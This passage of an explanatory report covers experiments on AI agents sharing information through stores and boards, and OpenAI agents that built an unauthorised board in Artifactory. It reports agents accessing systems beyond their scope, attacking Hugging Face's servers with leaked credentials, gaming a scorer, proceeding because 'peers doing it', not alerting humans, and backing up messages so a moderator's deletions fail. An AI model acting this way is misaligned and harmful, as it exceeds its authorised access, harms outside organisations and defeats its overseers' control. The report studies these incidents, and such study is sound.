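| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 4 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
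| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 50 |

The original prompts reproduced the broad pattern, including the gap between Haiku and Sonnet. GPT-5.4 mini's rate was 28 percentage points lower (95 percent confidence interval, 5 to 46 points). GPT-5.4 has no usable comparison because 49 of its 50 worlds had to be discarded.

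Agents made fewer cross-agent reads with the new prompts. These prompts told each agent that the other value "is not given in this assignment", which may have discouraged it from looking, and invited it to save values under names of its own choosing. Other changes make it hard to say how much of the drop came from the wording. The second researcher's software set the OpenAI models to reason less before answering. It also used a stricter parser to pick out the agent's chosen operation from its reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote a sentence or two before its command. The strict parser rejected 309 such replies, 308 of which the original parser's rule would have accepted, and these rejections removed all 50 of the model's worlds.

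GPT-5.4's lost worlds had a different cause. In the rebuilt version, the model often put several commands in one reply, which neither parser could handle. It never did this in the original version. The second researcher had reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. The researchers took 50 requests from GPT-5.4 mini, which had the same problem, and sent them both directly to OpenAI and through OpenRouter. Seven of the replies through OpenRouter contained more than one command, while none of the direct replies did.

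Exclusions like these can distort the results. In one later test of GPT-5.4 mini, 87 of the 173 rejected replies began with a command to write to the store. The rule was removing agents as they were about to leave something for a partner. This helps explain why, in that test, one agent read what another had written in 33 of 50 worlds in the original version and 6 of 29 in the rebuilt version.

The count of cross-agent reads can also be too high. With the new prompts, GPT-5 nano had 17 worlds with a cross-agent read, but its agents never listed the keys, so they never saw which keys others had saved. They had given their own results generic names such as "calc" and "temp", and another agent had used the same name and overwritten the value. In 61 of the 76 reads, the agent was opening a key it had written itself. Counting only reads of keys the reader had never written reduces the 17 worlds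 to 2. The same rule leaves every model's total in the original experiment unchanged, so accidental collisions do not explain those results.

The replication was not fully independent, because both researchers worked from the same group's design. The hashes also gave less protection than planned, because eight of the eleven sets of original runs date from 31 October, after the first researcher had seen early figures from the replication with new prompts. The tests with the private store, the deleted advice and the values left in advance came later and followed the planned order in both versions.

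### Whether the agents meant to communicate

The prompt gave agents a reason to save values for their own later use, and the entries make sense as private notes. In the biologists' terms, they look like cues. Abrahamsson and colleagues support this reading by comparing shared and private stores. GPT-6 Astra's partners wrote in every world whether or not anyone else could see the store, and without the advice to check again they wrote in 28 worlds with a shared store and 27 with a private one. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompts were identical and no agent could tell which kind of store it had when it first wrote. An agent that wrote in case others might read its entry would have written just as often in both.

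The agents' recorded reasoning is better evidence. In the original experiment, 381 partners read another agent's entry, and the researchers searched their reasoning for any reference to another worker, agent or process. Twenty-one partners made such a reference, including a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent that expected a value to be "in the cache from another worker". None of GPT-6 Astra's 100 partners did. Twenty of the 21 had done so before they saw another agent's entry, so they had probably inferred the other party from the task's wording. Most of the readers seem to have treated the store as a place to look up a missing variable.

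Agents can organise as a group without intending to. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studies a public wiki where thousands of agents started writing in June 2026. It reproduces most of the group's structure, such as how many agents gathered on each page and which parts they built their names from, using simple models in which each agent copies whatever is already visible.

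### When an agent could manage alone

The Tampere partners could not succeed without the missing number, but in most tasks an agent can either work alone or use what others have found. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, tested 13 models on such a task. Five copies of a model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. An agent could try each function on a limited number of inputs, usually eight, and then had to write a program to predict the rest. A perfect program scored 1, while one that always answered zero scored about 0.5.

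In the main comparison, all five agents had the same eight functions, but nothing in their instructions indicated this. Together they could collect up to 40 observations of each function instead of 8. Agents in some groups had no way to communicate. For the other groups, the researchers added one sentence to the prompt, "A shared message board is available", followed by the names of the tools for reading and posting. This wording suggests that there are other users but does not ask the agent to post.

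Google's Gemini 4 Argon gained most from the board. Its average score rose from 0.629 to 0.943. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 0.113 and GPT-6 Astra 0.104, while the other ten models gained little or nothing. GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never posted. Stronger models tended to post more. Size made no clear difference in the Tampere experiment, but that experiment measured whether agents saved results in their own workspaces, not whether they posted them on a board.

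Claude Fable 5.1 did post, about five messages per group, but its score rose by only 0.012. In most of its runs, the agents checked the board while it was still empty, solved the problem alone and posted a summary when they finished. Few agents came back to read these summaries. GPT-6 Astra failed in the same way in Tampere without the advice to check again. In the run that Eichhorn and colleagues describe in detail, Argon's agents contacted each other before they had used up their tries. One asked the others to wait, and they divided the remaining inputs among themselves. Astra's agents, given the same functions, compared results only after using seven of their eight tries.

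Agents also needed a reason to keep posting. When Sol's agents had 16 tries per function, they posted about the same number of messages before reading anyone else's whether they shared all eight functions (3.6 per group) or none (3.4 per group). After they had read a message, the groups with shared functions posted another 31.8 on average, and the groups without posted another 7.7. The agents apparently learned from the messages whether the others' data was useful to them. With 32 tries, when an agent could do fairly well alone, the benefit of the board largely disappeared.

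### A request from an unknown agent

In another version, Eichhorn and colleagues replaced the board with a shared folder that had a meaningless name and appeared inside each agent's workspace. The folder held one text file, signed by a fictional "Agent 006", which asked readers to add their data and any discoveries about the functions to the folder. The instructions mentioned neither the folder nor any other agents, but they told each agent to explore its entire workspace and read the files in it, so finding the request took little initiative.

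GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra responded most. With four or eight tries per function, their agents wrote messages in every run, and they wrote more when they shared functions. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote less, and Claude Fable 5.1 rarely wrote. Some Fable agents reasoned that the request was irrelevant to their assignment or might not be trustworthy. GPT-6 Luna never replied in 30 runs, although 149 of its 150 agents came across the file.

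The high rate of reading in Tampere therefore does not extend to every kind of trace. An agent can immediately use a number that completes its own sum, but a request offers it no immediate benefit, and answering takes effort that may never benefit it. An agent that answers Agent 006 is clearly writing for somebody else, whereas the Tampere entries leave open whether their writers were doing so.

When the researchers left the folder empty, no agent tried to communicate, although agents did answer a message when they found one. Every run started fresh, so nothing the agents wrote could accumulate across runs. But contact can begin without a planted request. *Is this machine playing?* (2026), which describes agents exploring a simulated island one at a time, reports that in early runs some agents accidentally found parallel runs and started interacting with them. The researchers then gave each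 agent its own view of the file system.

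## The message board that isolated OpenAI agents built in 2026

On 8 May 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run was trying to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task, but the agent kept looking for a way to finish it. It tried to get online through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran to supply its agents with software packages. The attempt failed, but the agent accidentally wrote a file to Artifactory in the process, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. A table in the report lists an earlier file, from 20 April, but does not describe what the agent that wrote it was doing.

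On 12 May, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents exploring Artifactory found notes like this one and began adding their own. They could write files there without breaking in because the shared login OpenAI had given them for installing packages also allowed it. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, a summary of a talk that OpenAI researchers gave on 5 August, describes the first file and the first note as one discovery. OpenAI's later report separates the accidental file from the note, an important distinction because only the note was meant for a reader.

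Over the next few weeks, the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information they found on the board. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it two days later, which erased the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

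OpenAI later searched its models' written reasoning from training to find out where the habit came from. In the cases it found, agents often first wrote notes into shared systems to extend their own memory or to test the system. Other agents that found these notes sometimes inferred that somebody else was there and that they could collaborate in the same place. Tummolini and colleagues had simulated a similar progression from cues to signals. OpenAI believes the habit came from training with an official tool for working with other agents, where collaboration was useful. In one of the training runs behind the model that later led the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, became much more common.

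### The test and the two models

The tests that OpenAI resumed on 7 July included tens of thousands of runs on ExploitGym, which measures hacking ability. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use it to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices.

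ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, had never been solved by any of its models. This share may be lower than the estimate because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so agents could have passed some of the impossible tasks by another route. The unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the board, which suggests that agents looked for help mainly because they were stuck.

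About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards turned off for the test. OpenAI says the internal model is similar in size to Sol and that it trained the model for persistence and collaboration between agents. Part of that training took place while the first message board was running, so it may have made the model more likely to look for such a channel.

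The agents also had a lot of time. OpenAI let some of them reason at far greater length than its public products allow, and some ran for days. The longer agents could work, the more likely they were to use the board.

### The first message

The agent that started the main board later named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. At about 16:00 UTC on 8 July, it discovered that it could create folders in Artifactory's cache, and it made several to see what this would let it do. Over the next seven hours, it worked out that its task was impossible, because the program discarded the output of the part containing the flaw. It had also noticed many other agents using the same cache, because Artifactory showed which packages they had fetched. "Could communicate via cache names!" it reasoned. At about 23:00, it created a folder whose name was the entire message, zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA.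 "No consumer" meant that nothing in the program used the output.

OpenAI's timeline dates the first message on the rebuilt Artifactory to 16:01. According to METR, PHASEONE10841 was only making test folders around then, so OpenAI may have counted one of these as a message. METR also found another board elsewhere in Artifactory that was active about five hours before PHASEONE10841's request. PHASEONE10841 did not know about that board, which never became as popular as the later one.

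Agents usually read the cache with a tool that listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so names beginning with "zz" appeared at the top. The other agents copied the prefix. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. PHASEONE10841 apparently didn't realise that it had started the messaging, and concluded that many agents had discovered it at the same time.

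Unlike the agents in the Tampere experiment, the agents on this board were almost bound to notice each other, because the messages included names and requests for replies. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one reasoned. The messages were so compressed that the investigators often found them hard to understand, but agents seemed to understand them at once. METR suggests they could do so because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

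By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were still a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started.

### Requests, findings and files

METR sorted the entries by patterns in their names, such as "ASK" or "RESULT" after the opening "zz".

| Type of entry | Number, 7 to 13 July |
|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 |
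| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as plans and holds | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

The largest category includes greetings, thanks and acknowledgements, so its size overstates how much knowledge the agents shared. About 75,000 other entries fit no category, and METR suspects that most were file fragments.

Requests were very common on the first evening. In a typical exchange, agent 9180 asked agent LIBRAW42535 for a piece of attack code that seemed relevant to its task. LIBRAW42535 replied that its code was for different software, but offered to review 9180's work if it sent the details. Later, agents mostly posted information and ideas, usually about ways to cheat. Some agents with identical tasks formed teams, and a few of these were still looking for the intended solution.

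The agents' first major finding was a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking into the program. They had this method within four hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators. It would have been enough to pass, but the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Most of the projects on the board were attempts to get around this imagined check.

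An entry's name had a length limit, so agents had to split longer material across several entries. From the morning of 9 July, they compressed each file, encoded it as letters and digits, and cut it into numbered fragments, each of which became the name of a separate entry. Many agents wrote scripts to send and reassemble files. METR identified 5,855 files, including some posted after 13 July, with an average of about 180 fragments each. The investigators could decode 4,489 of them, and the rest had missing or damaged fragments, at least in the copy of the board that OpenAI gave them.

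Agents could also use the board as their own memory. The containers they worked in were occasionally reset to an earlier state, and the agents lost their memory of recent work. Their messages stayed on the board, and some agents apparently began to back up their notes there. One agent found messages that it had written but could not remember.

### Mailboxes

As the board grew, it became difficult to read. By the evening of 9 July, the list of top-level entries took up 14 megabytes. An agent called AIC71C created a folder as a mailbox, so that replies to the agent would not add to the main list. It announced the folder on the board, but nobody ever posted in it.

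About five hours later, an agent called 23619E had the same idea, probably independently. It created an inbox and posted a message asking others to reply there. A few minutes later, it tried to leave a reply in the inbox of an agent called 23619B, found that 23619B didn't have one, and posted on the main list as usual. About five hours after that, 23619B left a message in 23619E's inbox, and later created its own. The two agents were apparently working on the same task.

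The first clear case of copying that METR found came later on 10 July. An agent looked at a third agent's inbox about seven minutes after it was created, reasoned that an inbox would leave it less to read than the whole board, and made one for itself. That inbox eventually held 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, METR had counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes. The convention spread partly through invitations and partly because agents could see other agents' inboxes on the board.

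### How PHASEONE10841 passed on its work

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent introduced itself on the board as PHASEONE[big]. ("[big]" replaces part of the name that OpenAI redacted.) It said it had exactly the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger remaining budget. It asked for the older agent's full notes and current status, and promised to give credit and collaborate.

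PHASEONE10841 decided at once to help, reasoning that the newcomer "can take over research". It compressed all its notes into a file and posted the file on the board in several messages. In another message, it explained that the agents on the board already had a way to work out the flags but could not use it because of the scorer's supposed check.

PHASEONE[big] put the file together and read it. It noted that its predecessor had already inspected a piece of source code, so it did not need to. It also learned that others were already investigating an outside computer that might be useful. It decided to thank PHASEONE10841 and coordinate with it.

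The recorded reasoning is fairly good evidence that the file saved PHASEONE[big] some work, because the agent named a step it was going to skip and gave the file as its reason. But there was no comparison run without the file, so nobody can say how much time the file saved or whether PHASEONE[big] would have taken the same direction anyway.

Timestamps in PHASEONE[big]'s messages suggest that it was dividing work between itself and other agents a little over an hour after its introduction. By 13:00 it had sent 31 assignments. "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything", it reasoned. PHASEONE10841, whose run had not quite ended, later repeated an experiment from a project its successor had started.

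### Assignments, holds and vetoes

METR estimates that PHASEONE[big] sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. The estimated share fell from closer to a fifth on 9 July to about a twentieth by 11 July, when other coordinators had become busier. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced to PHASEONE[big].

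Many agents used the same files and tools, so they also needed to avoid undoing each other's work. They began naming owners for shared resources and posting HOLD, STOP or VETO when others should wait or leave a resource alone. In one team, agent B owned a file that the others depended on. The file disappeared, and B did not answer. Agent D had a copy but worried about breaking the rule that only the owner could write the file. It recalled that in an emergency another team member had once waited a while and then acted, and it decided to do the same. D announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When B came back, it thanked D.

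Nothing on the board enforced these conventions, and they did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its HOLD, and suspected a reckless or hostile agent. Anyone could also post under any name, and on 13 July some agents began signing important messages.

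METR thinks the agents using the board reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But the agents never found a general way to trick the scorer during the period METR studied, and METR could not determine how much of their coordination helped rather than distracted them.

### Why agents wrote for others

When Eichhorn and colleagues planted a request from "Agent 006", some models rarely or never answered, but agents on the OpenAI board freely shared findings that had no clear benefit for their own tasks. Their reasoning often mentioned "peers" or the "collective". One agent thought it might be unfair to keep a discovery to itself, since others had their own tasks and deadlines. It also noted that its instructions did not mention helping other agents, which made the board risky.

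Some agents wrote information they could never use themselves. One considered leaving behind a script that would post information about the scorer to the board after the agent's run had ended. It reasoned, "So diagnostics not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add". METR found only a few cases of explicit trade, in which one agent helped another in return for the same help. METR didn't notice agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

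Other agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. PHASEONE[big] assigned recruiters to find volunteers, usually among agents with little budget left, and the recruiters sometimes pressured them. An agent called EARLY[big] still had a large budget and hesitated to end its run early. Others on the board told it to go ahead, and it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

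That last remark makes the sacrifice look less generous. EARLY[big] had already seen a flag obtained by cheating and believed the scorer would fail it, so it thought it had little to lose. Many of the volunteers were in the same position. Training is another possible explanation. A researcher told METR that these agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings, and they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. An agent's written reasoning may leave out the effect of a trained habit.

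### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack also began with a request. On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face, a site where companies and researchers share AI models and data. It thought the dataset might be useful and asked on the board whether anyone had login details. About a day later, an agent called 38148c found working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the public internet, and posted them.

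Early on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose files that should have been private. A second agent reproduced the result and posted instructions. A third, MARB051, dropped its own project, posted an alert and created a place on the board for organising the attack. The share of agents taking part rose rapidly from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent. That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 gained the ability to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and became one of the main coordinators, assigning other agents to different parts of the attack.

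The figure of over 90 percent refers to the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them may have taken part only briefly. In total, about 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained internal credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

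At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including JAN183411, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July.

METR used AI models to tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

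| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

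The two reports differ on the agents' main motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the investigators' view that the agents mainly wanted "to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it". METR has the better evidence, since the agents already had a way to work out the flags and about 60 percent of the 100 gave understanding the scorer as their primary reason. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, though, because most of the agents had both reasons and METR found the two hard to separate. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something interesting to share.

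Helping others comes last in the table, although the agents often mentioned it in their reasoning about the board. Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Most seem to have joined because posts on the board convinced them that the attack would help with a problem they all had.

### Knowing that it was out of scope

The agents often recognised that they were not supposed to attack Hugging Face. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", one reasoned. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of its task. Another agent admitted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but it had learned from the board that other agents were taking part and used this as a justification for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

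A few agents held back. One realised that another agent had uploaded malicious datasets and decided to stay out of it. A second could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines and chose not to, although it kept using stolen credentials. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the other agents on the board for consent. Another agent, apparently 38148c, the one that had found the credentials, vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person. The third agent did not send the email.

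No agent tried to tell a human, and METR's search found only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it, though they did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the board instead, as though the board had the authority to settle them.

### The limits of the two reports

OpenAI set the dates and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. Nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, so the account of May and June comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own report. METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report and limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrases much of that reasoning. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except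 where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that some decisions about drafting and redaction were influenced by a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it searched for every agent that had mentioned the board's location and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the earlier ones. To test how complete this set was, METR picked 100 messages at random and, for 93 of them, found the exact action that had produced the message. It concluded that it had a little over 90 percent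 of the activity on the main board. The larger set changed its understanding considerably. For example, the investigators had thought until the third visit that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

This selection works well for studying the board, but it leaves out agents that never found it, so METR's data cannot show how agents with the same tasks and budgets behaved without the board.

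The three investigators also could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the analysis and checked selected passages themselves. The Sol analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. METR warns that the analysts may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had given misleading answers. These problems are less likely to have distorted the counts of messages and agents than the table of motives, which the investigators did not have time to check in detail.

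The investigators could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, so they could not give its agents the same tasks with private caches, the way Abrahamsson and colleagues did with private stores. The evidence that messages changed what agents did comes from the timing of the messages and the agents' own reasoning. This evidence is strong for events such as the handover, where an agent stated what it had read and what it would do as a result, but weaker for claims about the board as a whole.

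Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the prompt. METR reports only that agents were told to use the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they used anything else. Without the full wording, outsiders cannot tell whether the prompt contained a phrase, like the Tampere advice to check again, that encouraged these agents to keep searching the cache.

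## How a pool outlives the runs that wrote it

An agent's context window disappears when its run ends, but the agent's findings can last in three ways. They can stay in the channel where the agent wrote them. Another agent or a person can copy them somewhere else. Or they can change the weights of a model that a developer trains while the channel is open.

In the invoicing program, the line about the clock stays in NOTES until somebody deletes it. If Tuesday's agent has pasted the line into another project's folder, deleting NOTES won't remove that copy. The developer may also be training the model on tasks like these. Agents that open NOTES pass more often, so the training would make later agents more likely to look for a file of that kind, even in a project that has none. To undo this, the developer would have to train the model further or go back to an older version.

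A file holds the fact about the clock word for word. The weights may hold the same fact, or only where to find it, or only a tendency to search for other agents' notes. Notes on a wiki that agents used in the spring of 2026 lasted both in the channel and in copies. The OpenAI message board returned after a wipe, which raises the question of what had lasted in the weights.

### Answers on a German wiki

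After the Hugging Face attack, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen searched the internet for other signs of AI agents. They found that agents had been writing to each other on DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers, and published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on 4 September 2026. De Marzo and colleagues probably modelled the structure of this wiki. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks under 3,700 names the agents gave themselves, or about five messages per name. The number of agents is unknown because one agent can use several names.

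The agents had to look up information on the web. According to report passages quoted in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), they were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write on it. Their messages suggested that each task had a time limit. Many agents had the same questions, so one that had found an answer could post it for others still working. TechSpot reports that this let slower agents respond almost instantly without doing the research. Agents also used the pooled answers to predict which questions would come next.

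Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that agents began posting lists of links on DSEWiki on 24 May, after making test edits on another wiki on 11 May. A human moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in a week, then dropped to zero on 22 June. A last burst followed on 1 and 2 July, on a different topic.

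According to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, the task didn't tell agents to collaborate, yet they left instructions for later agents. The four researchers had only the posts and could not read the agents' private reasoning or, presumably, the full prompt, so they could not rule out that a phrase in the prompt encouraged the behaviour. The posts are therefore weaker evidence of why the agents left instructions than of what they wrote.

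Before publication, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company could not respond to a report it had not seen, according to Geo News' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), which carries Reuters' account. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had turned wiki sites into improvised message boards and said such incidents called for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

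It is less clear when OpenAI first knew. The researchers wrote that the company found out a day before activity fell sharply, which would be around 21 June, and that it probably stopped the agents. Reuters' anonymous sources said that officials had known for weeks and kept quiet, and that some staff, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false.

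### Copies that survive a deletion

At times agents created about 400 pages a day while the moderator deleted about 100, according to Hesse (2026), in *OpenAI reagiert auf „Wiki Incident“ und kündigt neue KI-Regeln an*. On 19 June an agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. It posted a warning about this, ending with "If this page vanishes, try" and the name of a backup page that the moderator would reach last.

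The notice helped only agents that read it before the original page was removed. An agent that arrived later would have had to find the backup without it, perhaps in the wiki's list of pages. Still, anyone who wanted to remove the information now had to find two pages. The agent that made the backup also did not need to keep running, because the backup would stay available after its run ended.

Copies can also spread to other sites. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers soon found traces on at least 12 more websites, from before and after the period in the original report. Slade Byrd told Fortune that the agents had "tried a variety of venues". Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding more. But traces on another site may come from agents that started separately, not from copies of the same notes, in which case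 deleting one site's pages would not have affected the others.

The four researchers published the data they had collected, and Willison turned it into a 68-megabyte database that anyone can download or search. Even if the wiki deleted every page, an agent with web access could now read the old messages in that database, and the messages could also end up in the text that developers use to train new models. Neither is certain to happen, and the answers may be useless by now.

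OpenAI faced the same difficulty with its own message board. On 20 July its staff disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. But since 9 July agents had also kept files in an outside company's storage service, through a user's account, and OpenAI had to preserve and remove those files separately.

Before that shutdown, the board had outlasted many of its writers. Most of its active agents stopped on 12 July, but METR found that a later set of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July. These agents began signing their messages with a cryptographic method that the earlier agents had introduced. Nobody had retrained the model in between, so the practice had passed to them only through the board.

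### How the agents found the wiki

The posts don't settle why so many agents chose the same obscure website. Willison suggests that training may have put the wiki's location into the model's weights, so that new agents started out knowing where to go, but would like OpenAI to confirm this.

The mechanism is plausible because reinforcement learning updates usually change the probability of text the agent produced, including its commands, but not of text it only read. If an agent finds the wiki through a search, types its address, reads an answer and passes, the update makes typing that address slightly more likely. After enough such runs, an agent might type the address at the start, without searching.

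This could have happened only if the runs were part of training, and accounts differ on whether they were. Willison treats them as training runs, Ars Technica describes likely internal testing, and Hesse refers to evaluations. An evaluation doesn't change the model's weights, so later agents could have found the wiki only by searching, following a link, or using something the model had learned earlier.

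OpenAI's logs could probably show whether the agents had DSEWiki's address in their weights or each had to find the wiki for itself. If the address was in the weights, some agents would have gone straight to the wiki before anything in their context mentioned it. Otherwise, each agent's visit would follow a search or a link. The early test edits on another wiki and the traces on other sites fit a search for suitable places better than a memory of one address, at least in the beginning. By 1 July, agents could have been using both memory and search, because those that returned then could still have found old pages.

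### A wipe and a return

The Artifactory store is a clearer case because its messages did disappear. After the outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the store offline, withdrew the login that agents had been sharing, and restricted what agents could ask the software to do. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory. METR reports that OpenAI attests this erased every message, though OpenAI kept the old storage for its investigation, out of the agents' reach. Yet on 8 July agents started new boards on the fresh copy.

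The earlier agents had written messages inside files, but the new agents put theirs in folder names. OpenAI also reports that the new agents had been "trained during the window" in which the first board existed.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports, from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, that OpenAI started training its highly persistent experimental model on 11 June. The model had access to Artifactory and could benefit from messages that earlier models had left, so the pool had already outlived the model that began it. Those messages were available to the new model for more than three weeks of training, until the outage.

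Three things could explain why a board came back within two days. Training may have given the model a habit of looking for other agents and writing to them. The agents may have come up with the idea on their own, as the first ones did in May. Or they may have learned what to do from some surviving trace of the old board.

### Habit, rediscovery or surviving traces

Surviving traces are the least likely explanation for the main board. From PHASEONE10841's transcript, METR could follow how the founder arrived at the idea through its own tests, unaware even of the smaller board that others had already started. This evidence does not cover the founders of that smaller board, and material outside Artifactory could have survived the wipe. For example, agents in an unrelated training workload created a repository on Hugging Face on 26 May, although OpenAI has no evidence that it is connected to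 the July attack.

Rediscovery needs less coincidence than it seems to, because OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents. If each agent independently has a chance *p* of starting a board, the chance that at least one of *N* agents does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose *p* is only 1 in 10,000. With 30,000 agents, the chance of a board is still about 95 percent. These values are invented, but they show why a board's return alone is weak evidence about training. If training had made each agent ten times as likely to start one, the chance would have risen from 95 percent to nearly 100. The number of agents that have the idea independently would have changed more, from about 3 to about 30. That number is hard to observe, since an agent that comes across an existing board has no reason to start another.

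METR's findings fit this picture fairly well. Besides the two boards, agents found several other ways to communicate through Artifactory. Many agents reacted to the main board with surprise, which counts against their having remembered that the old board existed, but an agent can have a habit without remembering how it formed.

The main evidence for a learned habit is OpenAI's review of its training runs. In rare cases, agents had learned to use improvised channels even when they lacked the official collaboration tool, and training had then reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI thinks this probably made a message board a more obvious idea in July. Its figures support a limited version of this claim, since the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common in the training run it measured, but contact between agents as a whole did not. The switch from files to folder names also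 suggests that anything the weights carried over was the general idea that a shared service can hold messages, rather than a fixed procedure.

The explanations predict different results if OpenAI saved versions of the model from before and after its exposure to the first board.

| Test on a new, empty store | Learned habit | Independent rediscovery | Surviving traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the earlier version with the later one | The later version writes to other agents more often | Both write about equally often | Neither writes much |
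| Give the later version access to some old messages, then remove them | It writes in both cases | It writes in both cases | It writes mainly when the messages are there |

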